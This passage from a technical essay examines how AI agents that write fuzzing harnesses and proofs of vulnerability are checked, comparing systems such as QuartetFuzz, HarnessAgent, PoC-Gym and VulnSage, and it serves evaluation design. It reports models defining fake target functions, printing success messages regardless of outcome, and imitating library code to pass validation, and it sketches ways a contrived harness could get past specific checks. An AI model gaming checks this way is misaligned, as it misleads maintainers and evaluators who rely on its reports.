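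The scored challenges in the final came from 24 projects with 301 harnesses between them, but the ten Java projects had only 55 of these, and five of the ten had a single harness each. One of the five was HertzBeat, a monitoring system with about 78,000 lines of code. (These counts are a rough guide at best, since one harness that enters at the top of a program can reach more code than twenty that call small functions.)

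A fixed harness can also rule out a good tool. Google pointed out that Syzkaller, a fuzzer with a strong record of finding vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, wasn't suitable for the contest's kernel challenges. It tests the kernel as a whole by generating sequences of system calls, while each challenge came with a harness for specific parts of it.

The organisers knew about the problem and included five challenges without harnesses, which used FreeRTOS, jt808, lwIP, OpenSSL and sms4j. These challenges were unscored, and DARPA set aside no separate budget for them. Teams could also submit anything they found outside the supplied harnesses in any challenge, but those submissions were unscored too. Teams therefore had little reason to prepare for work outside the supplied harnesses. One of the 23 strategies in FuzzingBrain's system was for challenges without harnesses.

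### When the supplied harness is wrong

A bad harness from the organisers can lead everyone who uses it to file bad reports, all of which will reproduce, whereas a contrived harness from one agent produces one bad report.

Harness D, which passes the fuzzer's string to the public method `runHook`, is the difficult case. If the organisers had supplied it, every finalist would probably have triggered the detector within minutes. The rule about harness faults might not have helped, because the dangerous call is in the library's source code and the harness uses the library as documented. Someone would still have had to decide whether an attacker can control that argument in a real application.

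Fixing the harness in advance lets the contest organiser, rather than the competing agent, decide where the trust boundary lies. Unlike an agent that earns money from reports, the organiser has no reason to draw it in the wrong place. The organiser can also take the time to ask the project's developers, since one answer will serve every competitor. But the answer can still be wrong. The JXPath dispute began with a harness that no AI agent had written, and Sheng and colleagues found errors even in harnesses that projects had used for years.

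Something similar happened after the final, when a security firm, Ada Logics, checked some apparent vulnerabilities that the systems had found but the organisers hadn't planted. It did this before anyone told the projects. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that all 27 candidates reproduced. But several were not security problems. The developers of Apache POI, a library for Office documents, tell users to expect any type of exception when they process a document, so they wouldn't call an exception reported by a harness a vulnerability. Woeste recommends that future systems check a finding against the project's documentation before reporting it.

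Those were exceptions rather than injection findings, and came from harnesses the teams couldn't alter. So a fixed harness can show that certain bytes cause a certain event, but not that the project's developers consider it a vulnerability.

A supplied harness can also hide bugs. One harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, led to six planted bugs, four that made the program hang and two that used up its memory. Once a fuzzer had found an easy one, it kept running into the same hang and couldn't explore further. Zhang and colleagues report that the finalists found very few of the six. A system with its own harness might have reached the deeper bugs by calling a later stage of the library directly, which would have been useful here even though it is what makes harness B misleading.

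### Generating harnesses without rewarding them

Outside a contest, there may be no organiser to supply harnesses. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, mention the cost and expertise needed to write them by hand, which is why researchers have turned to language models for the job. A company that wants an agent to test its own software may therefore have no harnesses to fix in advance.

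AIxCC's organisers released a tool for this, SHERPA (Security Harness Engineering for Robust Program Analysis). AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* describes it as a generator of harnesses for attacker-controlled entry points, and the closing slides at the final listed it as available immediately.

SHERPA's choice of target is sensible because a harness that starts where outside data enters the software has to pass through the same checks as an attacker's input. SHERPA should therefore produce something like harness C rather than harness B, but it's less clear whether it does. *HarnessAgent* (2025) tested SHERPA and two other generators and found several problems that made their harnesses unreliable. However, the test was on internal functions in 29 C projects, which SHERPA wasn't built for, so it doesn't settle how well SHERPA would work with Java and injection detectors.

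Either a generator or a person could write the fixed harnesses without affecting the agent's incentives, as long as whoever earns the reward doesn't write them. For example, a company might run SHERPA on its software, have a developer review the harnesses and correct where they draw the trust boundary, and then freeze them. A separate agent would search for inputs and collect the reward. The generator would get no reward for a contrived harness, but it could still produce one by mistake, and the developer would have to catch it.

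This takes time for every new piece of software, and the searching agent still couldn't investigate a suspected bug in code that the frozen harnesses don't reach. It could at most ask for a new harness and wait. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests have the competing systems generate harnesses, as part of what they call full autonomy. If those harnesses counted towards the score, the organisers would need a way to decide which ones to trust.

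## The case for letting the agent write the harness and inspecting it

Most code has no harness, so there is often none to choose in advance. The alternative is to let the agent write its own and count its reports only if the harness passes inspection.

Several research groups have built systems that work roughly like this. They mostly wanted to catch honest mistakes, and they worked mainly on memory errors in C and C++. Predicting how well their inspections would work on a contrived harness and an injection detector therefore takes some extra reasoning.

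### Code without a harness

OSS-Fuzz runs harnesses for about 1,300 open-source projects, but these leave large gaps in code coverage. According to Amusuo and colleagues, Google pays up to $15,000 for adding a project with harnesses that reach half its code, but few people take up the offer. Google has therefore been developing OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a group of language-model agents that write harnesses for functions the existing ones barely cover. Each harness costs about $0.94 in model fees, and the system has found 30 previously unknown bugs.

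Some of the best evidence that new harnesses find new vulnerabilities comes from OGHarn, a tool Sherman and Nagy describe in *No Harness, No Problem*. OGHarn builds harnesses by trial and error from a library's public function declarations, keeping only those that compile, run properly and reach new code. In a test on 20 C libraries, it found 41 vulnerabilities, and the libraries' developers confirmed all of them. Fifteen were in four libraries that had no harnesses, so an agent restricted to existing harnesses could not have found them.

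Agents can also write harnesses quickly. A FuzzingBrain post reports that its team generated 472 harnesses in two weeks for Chromium and its dependencies. The team dropped 52 candidate vulnerabilities after its own checks and filed 30. When the post appeared, developers had acknowledged 16 of these and rejected three as false.

### What the false-report rates measure

Maintainers have reason to be wary of AI-generated harnesses. Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated harnesses and bug reports, and 58% did not respond. Responses ranged from receptive (24%) to outright refusal (10%), and the main concern was trust. Maintainers had already received reports from automated tools with convincing stack traces when the fault was in the harness.

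Sheng and colleagues warn that generated harnesses have produced false reports "at rates as high as 94%". The figure comes from NEXZZER, the 2025 generator mentioned earlier, which filtered its 7,291 crashes down to about 440. The 94% is therefore the share of raw crashes that the tool discarded automatically, not the share of reports sent to maintainers that were false. It also doesn't measure how often harnesses written by language models are wrong, because Sheng and colleagues class NEXZZER with the traditional tools.

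The same paper compares this 94% with 4.8% for the researchers' own system, QuartetFuzz. But the 4.8% is the share of finished reports that maintainers rejected. Before filtering, QuartetFuzz attributed 44 of 81 crashes (54%) to its own harnesses, which is still better than 94%, but by a much smaller margin.

Other figures vary just as much. In *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their generator, SynapseFlow, with three others on 25 C projects, using the same language model for all four. They removed duplicate crashes and those in the harness's own code, then sorted the rest by hand.

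| Generator | What the researchers counted | False |
|---|---|---|
| NEXZZER | 7,291 crashes before filtering | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 5,080 crashes in tests by Amusuo and colleagues | 71% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 47 distinct crashes in the SynapseFlow comparison | 98% |
| PromeFuzz | 49 distinct crashes in the SynapseFlow comparison | 57% |
| PromeFuzz | 29 crashes in its developers' own paper | 10% |
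| SynapseFlow | 40 distinct crashes in its developers' comparison | 23% |
| QuartetFuzz | 81 crashes before filtering | 54% |
| QuartetFuzz | 42 reports sent to maintainers | 5% |

PromeFuzz's rate is 10% or 57%, depending on who counted, which software they tested and which model they used. I would not put much weight on any single row of the table. But the table does show that a large share of raw crashes can be false, so someone or something has to inspect them.

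Even the crashes that count as real need careful interpretation. Of the 31 real bugs SynapseFlow found, 24 were in functions that the researchers class as deprecated or unsafe. A library's developers might well say that nobody should pass untrusted data to those functions. The same objection could apply to `runHook` in harness D.

### QuartetFuzz's four principles

Sheng and colleagues built QuartetFuzz, which they published in May 2026, to test a harness before any long fuzzing run begins. They define a correct harness by four principles:

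- Logic correctness: the harness has no bugs of its own, such as leaking memory or carrying data over from one run to the next.
- API protocol compliance: the harness calls the library's functions in a valid order and with valid arguments.
- Security boundary respect: the harness uses the library's public functions and doesn't skip the checks they make.
- Entry point adequacy: the function that receives the fuzzer's bytes leads to code worth attacking, and not just to a logging helper.

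For contrived harnesses, the boundary principle matters most. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
for every input b and every place p in the library:
    crash(H(b), p)
        implies
    there exist H' in Public and an input b'
        such that crash(H'(b'), p)
```

H is the harness under inspection, and `crash(H(b), p)` means that the oracle reports a fault at place p when H runs on b. A place is a specific line in a function. Public is the set of harnesses that call only public functions and obey the protocol principle, which harness B breaks.

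H' can look completely different from H and use a different input, so the principle allows an internal call as a shortcut if an outsider could have caused the same crash by a longer route.

No program can decide this in general, because it would have to rule out every possible H' before rejecting H. QuartetFuzz approximates it with a call graph, a map of which functions call which. It works backwards from the target code to the public functions that lead there and picks the one with the shortest path. If it finds none, it falls back on an internal function, and a language model judges whether that is acceptable. The system therefore treats the principle as a preference, although the formula makes it a strict requirement.

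### Two probes

QuartetFuzz divides the work between three agents. The first chooses what to test, usually a whole feature such as parsing a PNG image. The second works out how to call the library by reading its source and two or three existing callers, and it has to cite a file and line for every rule. The third writes the harness, gets it to compile and then tries to break it.

It does this with two probes. The reach check runs the harness on one input in a debugger, with a breakpoint on the target function, and returns whether execution reached it and which functions the harness called. The run check runs the harness on one input with AddressSanitizer and a leak detector, and returns any fault.

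The agent reads its own harness, picks the rules that the code looks most likely to break, and writes an input to test each one. For example, it might supply a single byte to see whether the harness stops early when the input is too short. If an input never reaches the target, or causes a crash that the agent blames on the harness, the agent has to repair the harness. If the agent blames the crash on the library, the crash is reported as a bug. Once every test passes, the harness gets a ten-minute fuzzing run.

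Sheng and colleagues generated harnesses for 100 targets with and without the probes. With the probes, 96 harnesses compiled and covered some code, compared with 84 without them. The 12 harnesses lost without the probes all compiled and ran but never reached their targets, so a test that checks only whether a harness compiles and runs would have accepted them.

### QuartetFuzz's results

The researchers ran the full system on 23 open-source projects, with five harnesses for each. These 115 harnesses produced the 81 crashes mentioned above. QuartetFuzz attributed 44 to the harness and reported the other 37. Rerunning four projects with better starting inputs added five more reports. Of the 42 reports, maintainers fixed 20, confirmed nine and rejected two, and had not yet answered the other 11. Excluding those 11 raises the rejection rate from 4.8% to 6.5%, which is still low.

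According to the paper, QuartetFuzz intercepted 58 crashes before they could become false reports, 44 from the new harnesses and 14 from the audit of 586 existing ones. An agent judged the 44, so a few may have been real bugs that nobody reported.

Maintainers confirmed 45 of the 53 faults from that audit and had merged repairs for 35 of them. Some faults had kept the fuzzer from reaching some code rather than causing false reports. In one example from FuzzingBrain, the harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes YAML files, treated a helper function's success code as a failure and quit after the first piece of valid input. About half of the harness had never run. A one-character repair increased coverage about fifteenfold. Another repair exposed a memory error that had been in OpenSSL, the encryption library, for more than 25 years.

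This is good evidence that the logic and protocol principles pick out faults that developers want to fix. But the audit left out the other two principles, because the researchers don't hold a library's own developers to them. Sheng and colleagues tested those two separately, by asking the agent to choose which function to fuzz and comparing its choice with a human expert's. The choices matched in 91 of 100 cases. However, all 100 human-written harnesses started from a public function, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would recognise a harness that starts from an internal function, as B does.

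### Learning the rules from real callers

OSS-Fuzz-Gen has a harder task because it targets functions deep inside a project, where a harness usually skips the checks that a normal caller would make. Its agents write a harness, run it and revise it based on the result until they find what looks like a real bug, stop gaining coverage or run out of attempts. In 2025, Amusuo and colleagues added two more agents and called the result FalseCrashReducer.

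The first new agent works before anyone writes the harness. It reads the target function and its callers and lists constraints on how to call it. These cover how to construct the inputs, what values they may take, how they depend on each other, and what to call before and after. The paper's example is a function in LibRaw, which reads camera image files. The function needs a valid image object but doesn't check for one, so a harness that passes random bytes crashes it at once. The agent works out that the first argument must be a valid image object, that a particular setup function must run first, and that the plane number must be less than the number of planes in the image.

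The researchers tested this on 1,555 functions from 336 projects. With the constraints, 63% of the harnesses they checked satisfied every constraint, up from 39%. But total crashes fell only from 5,080 to 4,835, or 4.8%. (The paper's results table gives 15.0%, which is the sum of the reductions in three subsets.) Of 20 remaining crashes the researchers examined, 16 were in functions the agent hadn't analysed, either because the harness also called other functions or because the crash was deeper in the code.

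The second new agent checks crashes after they occur. OSS-Fuzz-Gen already had an agent that sorted crashes into harness errors and program errors. For each supposed program error, the new agent works out what input caused the crash, finds where the project calls the function, and looks there for checks that would have stopped such an input. It accepts the crash only if its analysis suggests that someone could trigger it from one of the project's external entry points.

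In one case, a harness passed a single byte to a function in FlexBuffers, a data-storage format, and the function read past the end of the input. The function that crashed does lack a check, but the agent ruled the crash out because the project's own program first calls a verification function, which rejects input that short.

This second agent had a much larger effect, rejecting 1,696 of 2,785 supposed program errors (61%), but it is less clear how many of those decisions were right. The researchers reviewed 20 of its analyses and considered only ten reliable. They also ran it three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same conclusion all three times for 68% of them. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a current model would probably do better.

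The reasons for the disagreements are more worrying than their number. Of the ten inconsistent cases the researchers examined, five came from different assumptions about how people use the software. In another, one run accepted a crash because three public functions could trigger it, while a second run rejected it because the project itself always used those functions correctly. A better model could still fail to resolve this, since the code doesn't show who else might call them.

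### Fake functions

The inspections described so far assume that the agent is trying to write a good harness. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, a revised version of the HarnessAgent study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found models that passed inspection without writing a good one.

Earlier generators accepted a harness if it called the target function, survived a short fuzzing run and increased coverage. When models failed to produce a working call to the real function, they sometimes defined a fake function with the same name inside the harness and called that instead. Such a harness compiled, contained a call to the expected name and ran new code without testing the library.

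Yang and colleagues had models write harnesses for 85 C functions and counted these fakes among the harnesses that passed. They first gave each model only the task and the function's declaration, then added header files and examples of how other code used the function.

| Model | Fakes with little information | Fakes with headers and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 56 | 0 of 64 |
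| GPT-5-Mini | 10 of 56 | 5 of 70 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13 of 57 | 3 of 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 of 61 | 23 of 70 |

For three of the models, most of the fakes disappeared once the models had better information, which suggests that they had been making up for what they lacked. DeepSeek V3.2 produced almost as many as before. The researchers describe the models as bypassing validation, but the counts don't show whether a fake was a trick or a placeholder that the model never replaced, and either could pass the inspection.

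HarnessAgent's remedy is to parse the harness's source code and reject the harness if it defines a function with the target's name. The model then has to try again. Given little information, GPT-5-Mini produced 46 genuine harnesses without this check and 49 with it. In the full system, switching the check off lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points for C and 18 for C++.

A harness that calls the real function can still misuse it. When Yang and colleagues used HarnessAgent to look for new bugs in 11 libraries, it reported 15 real bugs and 43 false ones. Most of the false reports came from harnesses that called internal functions in the wrong state, freed memory that the library still owned, or passed arguments that made no sense.

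### Inspecting harnesses A, B and D

None of these studies tests its inspection on an injection detector, so the table applies QuartetFuzz's four principles by hand to three of the `Publisher` harnesses. It assumes that Jazzer's detector replaces AddressSanitizer as the oracle, and that starting a process counts as a dangerous operation.

| Principle | A (starts the process itself) | B (calls an internal method) | D (calls public `runHook`) |
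|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Protocol | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Boundary | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Entry point | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Sheng and colleagues define the logic principle by comparing a run of the harness with a replay of only its library calls, using the same arguments in a fresh process. If the replay causes no fault, the harness shouldn't cause one either. Harness A makes no library calls, so the replay does nothing, yet Jazzer reports an injection when the harness runs. The fault must therefore be in the harness. QuartetFuzz doesn't run this replay, but its reach check would also catch A, because execution never reaches a breakpoint in `Publisher`. A also fails the entry-point principle, since it has no entry into the library.

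Oddly, the boundary principle accepts A. It covers only crashes at places in the library, and A doesn't cause any there.

Harness B passes the replay test because `runConverter` starts `jazze` no matter what calls it. But B violates the boundary principle, and the protocol check that requires the library to export every function the harness calls would also flag it.

To apply the boundary principle to B, an inspector has to choose the right crash location. For a memory error, this is normally the line in the library that made the bad access. Jazzer's command-injection detector, however, hooks a call inside `ProcessBuilder` that is the same for every caller. If the inspector used that call as the location, B would pass, because harness D triggers the detector there using only a public method. The inspector has to use the last line in `Publisher` before the call to `ProcessBuilder` instead.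 This is easy to get right, but someone adapting QuartetFuzz to Java would have to know about it.

Harness D passes everything. If anything, QuartetFuzz might seek it out. The system ranks functions by a danger score:

```
danger(f) = sum of unsafe(g) / distance(f, g)
```

The sum covers every function g that f can reach within 20 calls, and `unsafe(g)` counts the memory operations and pointer uses in g. `Publisher` has none of the C operations on the list, so it would score zero and QuartetFuzz would ignore it. If `ProcessBuilder.start()` had an unsafe count of 1 instead, `runHook`, which is one call away from it, would score 1, and `convert`, which is two calls away, would score 0.5. The agent would then start with harness D.

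FalseCrashReducer would probably handle B well. Its first agent could read `convert` and conclude that the program name must be `doc`, `png` or `txt`, and a harness that met this constraint would never trigger the detector. If the first agent missed it, the second could find the same check when it looked at the callers. For D, neither agent would find a caller inside the library, so they would have to guess how applications use `runHook`. Such guesses produced different answers from one run to the next.

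HarnessAgent's check for fake functions wouldn't reject A, which doesn't define any, but its requirement to call the target function would. An agent could get past both by adding a line:

```java
new Publisher().convert(text);
new ProcessBuilder(text).start();
```

This calls the real library with the fuzzer's bytes and covers real code, and the second line triggers the detector. The same parser could also reject any harness that calls a known sink. That would stop this version and a harness that gives the library a piece of code to run, as long as the sink call is visible in the source. It wouldn't stop B or D, or the HSQLDB harness that restores an unsafe setting.

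HarnessAgent also rejects any harness that crashes during its first 60 seconds of fuzzing, assuming that a crash that early is probably the harness's fault. If a Jazzer finding counted as a crash, this rule would reject harnesses A, B and D, since the fuzzer can reach the marker within seconds in all three. But it would also reject harness C on a version of `Publisher` with no file-name check, where the vulnerability is real and easy to find. An agent could also get a contrived harness past the rule by making the fuzzer solve a small puzzle first, delaying the report until after the first 60 seconds.

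### Java without a call graph

QuartetFuzz has had some success outside C and C++. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, it reported three bugs in the Java library PDFBox and two in the JavaScript engine GraalJS. Maintainers fixed four of the five and confirmed the other.

These runs had no call graph, however. A language model chose the functions and judged whether a harness respected the security boundary by reading the source. For harness B, no mechanical analysis would have shown that `convert` comes before `runConverter`. The model might easily find this order in a class as short as `Publisher`, but finding it would be harder in a large project where the check is several files away. Five correct reports are encouraging, but too few to show how often the model gets the boundary wrong.

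A call graph would only help so far, because it shows that `convert` can lead to `runConverter` without showing which strings get through.

### Who does the inspecting

The agent that writes a QuartetFuzz harness also chooses which rules to test, writes the inputs that test them, decides what is to blame for a crash and judges when the harness is ready. If it wrongly believes that applications call `runConverter` directly, it will probably still believe so when it inspects harness B. The probes can correct a mistake about whether the code reaches a function, because the debugger's output doesn't depend on what the agent believes, but they can't correct a mistake about who an attacker is.

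A separate agent helps only if it does its own research. FalseCrashReducer's second agent started from another agent's explanation of each crash. Amusuo and colleagues found that this explanation was the source of most of the second agent's errors about where and why a crash happened.

Rewards would make the problem worse. Sheng and colleagues let their agent choose how many rules to test, which is reasonable for an agent with no stake in the result. An agent that earned money for each report would earn more by choosing rules its harness was sure to pass. At a minimum, whoever pays for the reports would have to choose the tests and run them.

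In its post, FuzzingBrain describes the boundary principle as a judgement call and warns that a general-purpose model without knowledge of the project gives a different rationale each time and tends to reject anything that looks internal. The team therefore has a senior reviewer sign off on borderline cases, ideally someone who has read the library's security policy and knows its history. At the Chromium project's pace of about 47 harnesses per working day, that reviewer would get nearly five borderline cases a day even if only one harness in ten were borderline.

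## The case for requiring a traced path into the dangerous function

A reviewer who reads a harness has to predict what it will do, but running the harness makes it possible to record where the input string goes. A traced-path requirement would let the agent write any harness, but would count a detector report only if the trace shows that outside data entered the project at an approved entry point and passed through the project's own code to the dangerous function.

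A script can collect this evidence while the program runs, so nobody has to trust the agent's account of its own harness. Jazzer already prints part of it, the stack trace, with each finding.

How much the evidence proves depends on what the script checks. The table lists five checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. It shows the result of using each one alone on the three `Publisher` harnesses that trigger the detector: A, which starts the process itself; B, which calls an internal method; and D, which calls the public method `runHook`.

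| Check | A | B | D | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink: the run reached the sink | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Documented |
| Call stack: project code lies between the harness and the sink | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Documented in a looser form |
| Entry point: the first project function called is on a list that the agent didn't write | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on the list | Partly documented |
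| Data flow: the string at the sink derives from data that entered there | Rejects | Rejects | Depends on the list | Inference |
| Repair: the report disappears when someone repairs the suspected flaw | Rejects | Depends on the repair | Depends on the repair | Inference |

"Documented" means a published system uses the check to accept or reject programs written by an agent. All the verdicts on the three harnesses are inferences, because none of these systems used Jazzer's detectors.

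### Reaching the sink

If the sink is `ProcessBuilder.start()` itself, every command-injection report from Jazzer passes the sink check. The check is more useful if the sink is a particular line of the project's code. Harness A never runs any code in `Publisher`, so it would fail that check.

Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT A VALID EXPLOIT*, tested this stricter version on Java. Their system, PoC-Gym, gives a coding agent a project with a known vulnerability and prompts it to write a Java program that exploits the vulnerability. This kind of proof of vulnerability (PoV) serves as both harness and fuzzer, because it specifies which function to call and what input to pass.

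CodeQL first lists possible paths from places where outside data enters the project to dangerous calls of the relevant kind. A language model picks up to five of these paths, and the agent makes a separate attempt with each. PoC-Gym uses AspectJ, a tool that inserts extra code into Java programs, to record which lines run. A PoV passes if it meets three conditions:

```
the exit code is 0
and the output contains the agreed success message
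and the run reached the sink at the end of the path
```

The agent controls the exit code and the message, so only the sink condition rests on outside evidence. If a PoV fails, the agent gets a short explanation and can try again, up to ten times in all. (The paper defines a successful PoV as one that calls a public entry point, but none of the three conditions tests for that.)

The researchers used 20 vulnerabilities and three models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b. They also made attempts without a path and dropped the sink condition for those. Their benchmark records which method contains each vulnerability, so they could rerun every passing PoV and check whether it ran any line of that method.

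| | Runs | Passed the automatic conditions | Reached the vulnerable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path given | 60 | 52 | 22 |
| Path given, sink condition applied | 278 | 64 | 43 |
| Total | 338 | 116 | 65 |

The share of passing PoVs that never ran the vulnerable method fell from 58% without a path to 33% with one. The researchers point out that the sink condition may not explain the whole drop, because the agents also saw the path in their instructions.

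One reason the share was still as high as a third is that the required sink was often the wrong one. For example, Hutool, a library of Java utilities, had a flaw in its archive-unpacking code. The model picked a path that ended at a line for opening a JAR file and listing its contents. The agent then wrote a PoV for that line, which passed without running the flawed code. An earlier version of the paper classes 60% of the chosen paths as invalid.

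Passing PoVs also skipped much of the path, running on average between 43% and 58% of its steps, depending on the model. Harness B also skips part of the path when it reaches the dangerous line in `runConverter` without running `convert`.

Reaching the vulnerable method wasn't enough either. The earlier version reports that manual inspection rejected 71.5% of the successful PoVs, which fits 83 of the 116. The vulnerable-method test rejected only 51. If both figures describe the same 116, at least 32 PoVs ran the vulnerable method but failed manual inspection. The later version doesn't explain these cases, because the researchers inspected only the PoVs that didn't run the method.

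They traced some of those misses to a bad path or a bad description of the vulnerability. In others, the fault was in the PoV itself:

- Some PoVs produced the result directly. For a flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework for remote calls between Java programs, one PoV supplied its own script engine and ran the script there.
- Some imitated the library. One defined its own method for unpacking ZIP files without checking their paths, and labelled it as the vulnerable code in a comment.
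- Some reported success regardless. Another PoV for Dubbo looked for a file that a successful attack would create, then printed the success message even if the file wasn't there.
- Some used the library as its developers intended. The library plexus-utils had a flaw in how it handled quotation marks in commands. The PoV simply asked the library to run `touch`, a program that creates files, and then found the new file.
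- Some tried everything. One listed the methods of a class, picked those with names like `unpack` or `extract`, and called them with various arguments.

An external detector like Jazzer's would eliminate the false success messages, since the PoV would no longer report its own result. It wouldn't help with the plexus-utils case, which is almost identical to harness D. If the PoV had used the library to run `jazze` instead of `touch`, Jazzer would have reported a critical command injection.

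An agent's own description of a path is weaker evidence than a recorded path. In *FaultLine*, Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) had a language model trace the data from source to sink, work out the conditions along the way, and then write and repair a PoV. FaultLine uses no language-specific analysis tools, so it works on Java, C and C++. Nitin and colleagues report successful PoVs for 16 of 100 known vulnerabilities, compared with nine for CodeAct 2.1, a general-purpose agent.

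Gezgin and colleagues reran FaultLine's published PoVs for the 14 projects that both studies covered. Five succeeded, four ran without reaching the vulnerability, and four didn't build, which may just reflect the age of the projects. FaultLine's developers hadn't replied to a request to confirm these results. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) also criticizes FaultLine and attributes its poor precision to inconsistencies in the model's reading of the code.

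### What the call stack shows

The call stack lists the functions that have started and not yet returned. When harness B triggers the detector, the stack runs from the harness to `runConverter` to `ProcessBuilder`. With harness A, nothing from `Publisher` appears between the harness and `ProcessBuilder`. The same is true of the two-line harness that calls `convert` and then starts the process itself, because `convert` has returned by then.

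A script that looks for library code anywhere on the stack will also accept a harness that passes the library a callback that calls the sink. The script should instead trace the stack back from the sink and reject the report if it reaches harness code before library code.

Two published systems use the looser version. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that writes PoVs for JavaScript packages from reports of known vulnerabilities. For command injection, the PoV has to make the package run a particular program. PoCGen then searches the call stack for the function it identified as the attacker's entry point, and rejects the PoV if that function is missing. Finally, it uses a language model to check whether the PoV exploits the reported vulnerability.

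*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnSage, which searches Java and JavaScript packages for new vulnerabilities. For code injection, VulnSage requires a library function on the call stack. For command injection, it rejects any PoV whose text calls a command function directly. The researchers say they added such checks to stop the agent from cheating, so they clearly had something like harness A in mind. An agent could get past the text check by having Java look up the function under a name assembled at runtime, but the call stack would still expose this.

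### Choosing the entry points

To reject harness B, the evaluator needs a list of functions that outsiders can call. PoCGen loads the package and lists every function the package exports to other programs. A language model ranks these functions but can't add others. VulnSage builds its list from the public methods of public classes.

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) presents LLMVD.js, which relies on language models for this step. One agent looks for possible flaws, a second judges whether an outsider could reach them, a third works out what input is needed, and a fourth writes and runs the PoV. The agents treat every exported function as open to outsiders, but no script checks that the finished PoV uses one.

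| System | Entry points | What confirms a hit | Success on known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCGen | Exported functions, listed by a script | A side effect, the call stack and a model's review | 395 of 560 (71%) |
| LLMVD.js | Exported functions, identified by agents | A side effect, followed by human review | 433 of 517 (84%) |
| VulnSage | Public methods of public classes, listed by a script | A side effect and checks against cheating | 254 of 475 (53%) |

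The success rates aren't directly comparable because the three systems were tested on different selections of packages from the SecBench.js collection, and PoCGen starts from a written report of the vulnerability while the others have to find it. PoCGen also solved 76 of 126 vulnerabilities (60%) that became public after its model's training data ended.

Ni and colleagues ran LLMVD.js and PoCGen on the same 299 packages and checked the results by hand. They rejected 26 of the 294 PoVs that LLMVD.js had passed and 25 of PoCGen's 278, about 9% in each case, although only PoCGen checks the call stack. For command injection, they rejected only one PoV from each system. Every package in the comparison had a real vulnerability, so these low rates may not hold for packages without one.

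On 260 newly released packages, when nobody knew in advance which were vulnerable, LLMVD.js passed PoVs for 84. The researchers accepted 36 of them and rejected the other 57%, compared with a 12% rejection rate on the 517 public benchmark vulnerabilities. The rate was probably higher because many of the new packages had no vulnerability, so any PoV that passed for them was false. The researchers also think their rules were strict and may have excluded some real vulnerabilities.

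An entry-point check would have caught only some of the false PoVs. On packages with known flaws, including a private collection, the researchers rejected 69 in total:

| Reason for rejection | All types | Command injection only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in a built-in object that an attacker couldn't supply | 34 | 0 |
| Replaced part of the environment, such as a built-in function | 20 | 11 |
| Used internal code, tests or examples | 11 | 1 |
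| Assumed files containing the payload, or changed environment variables | 3 | 1 |
| Needed an outside tool such as a web browser | 1 | 1 |

Only the 11 PoVs that used internal code resemble harness B. For command injection, the usual problem was that the package needed a different operating system or missing software, and the agent wrote a stand-in for it. This could easily be an honest attempt to get the package running. The researchers suggest telling the agents more clearly which functions and environments count.

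The entry-point check also doesn't reject harness D if the list of entry points includes every public function. PoCGen's and VulnSage's rules would both allow `runHook`. Excluding it requires knowing how the website uses `Publisher`, as does inspecting the harness.

Chen and colleagues ran VulnSage on about 140,000 Java and JavaScript packages, and its analysis raised 2,413 alerts. For 672 of these, VulnSage produced a program that ran the suspected path, but only 183 of those programs exploited a real vulnerability.

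The paper counts a path as a vulnerability only if it is both unintended and exploitable. The other 489 programs (73%) ran a path from a public function to a dangerous one, but the path didn't meet that definition. Results were similar for command injection in Java, where 19 of 66 programs exploited a real vulnerability, but much worse for path traversal in JavaScript, where 7 of 196 did. The JavaScript result would be expected if many packages include a function meant to open whatever file the caller names.

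Developers and researchers can also disagree about whether a path is a vulnerability. The private collection that Ni and colleagues used contains 259 packages with a known path to a dangerous function but no published security advisory. Some lacked an advisory because few people used them, and others because their developers expected the calling program to clean the input first. The researchers still accepted PoVs for 244 of them as valid.

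### Following the string

A harness can enter through an approved function and still bring in the marker by another route. For example, if `Publisher` read the names of its converters from a settings file, a harness could write `jazze` into that file and then call `convert` with an ordinary file name. The call stack would show entry through the approved function, but an attacker who controls only the file name couldn't have changed the settings file. The PoVs that assumed suitable files or changed environment variables worked in much the same way.

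To catch a contrived harness, the evaluator has to trace the data that reaches the dangerous function. Taint tracking marks data as it enters the program and passes the mark on whenever the program copies or combines marked data. If the string that reaches the function has no mark, it didn't come from the tracked input. Taint tracking has long been used to find vulnerabilities, and using it to decide whether an agent's harness counts is a small extension.

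There may be a version that takes less work. The evaluator could replace the marker with another nonsense word at the call to the approved function and see whether the new word reaches the sink. The replacement has to happen at that call because, if the evaluator only changed the fuzzer's bytes, a harness that copied them into both the file name and the settings file would still pass. This test would miss some real vulnerabilities, for instance where the input carries a checksum that no longer matches after the replacement.

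Taint tracking can mark too little data or too much. A tracker that follows only copying will lose the mark when a program uses the input to look up a value in a table. If it compensates by marking too much, harmless data looks dangerous. VulnSage, for example, marks a whole array once one marked item goes into it, and its developers list this among the causes of false alerts.

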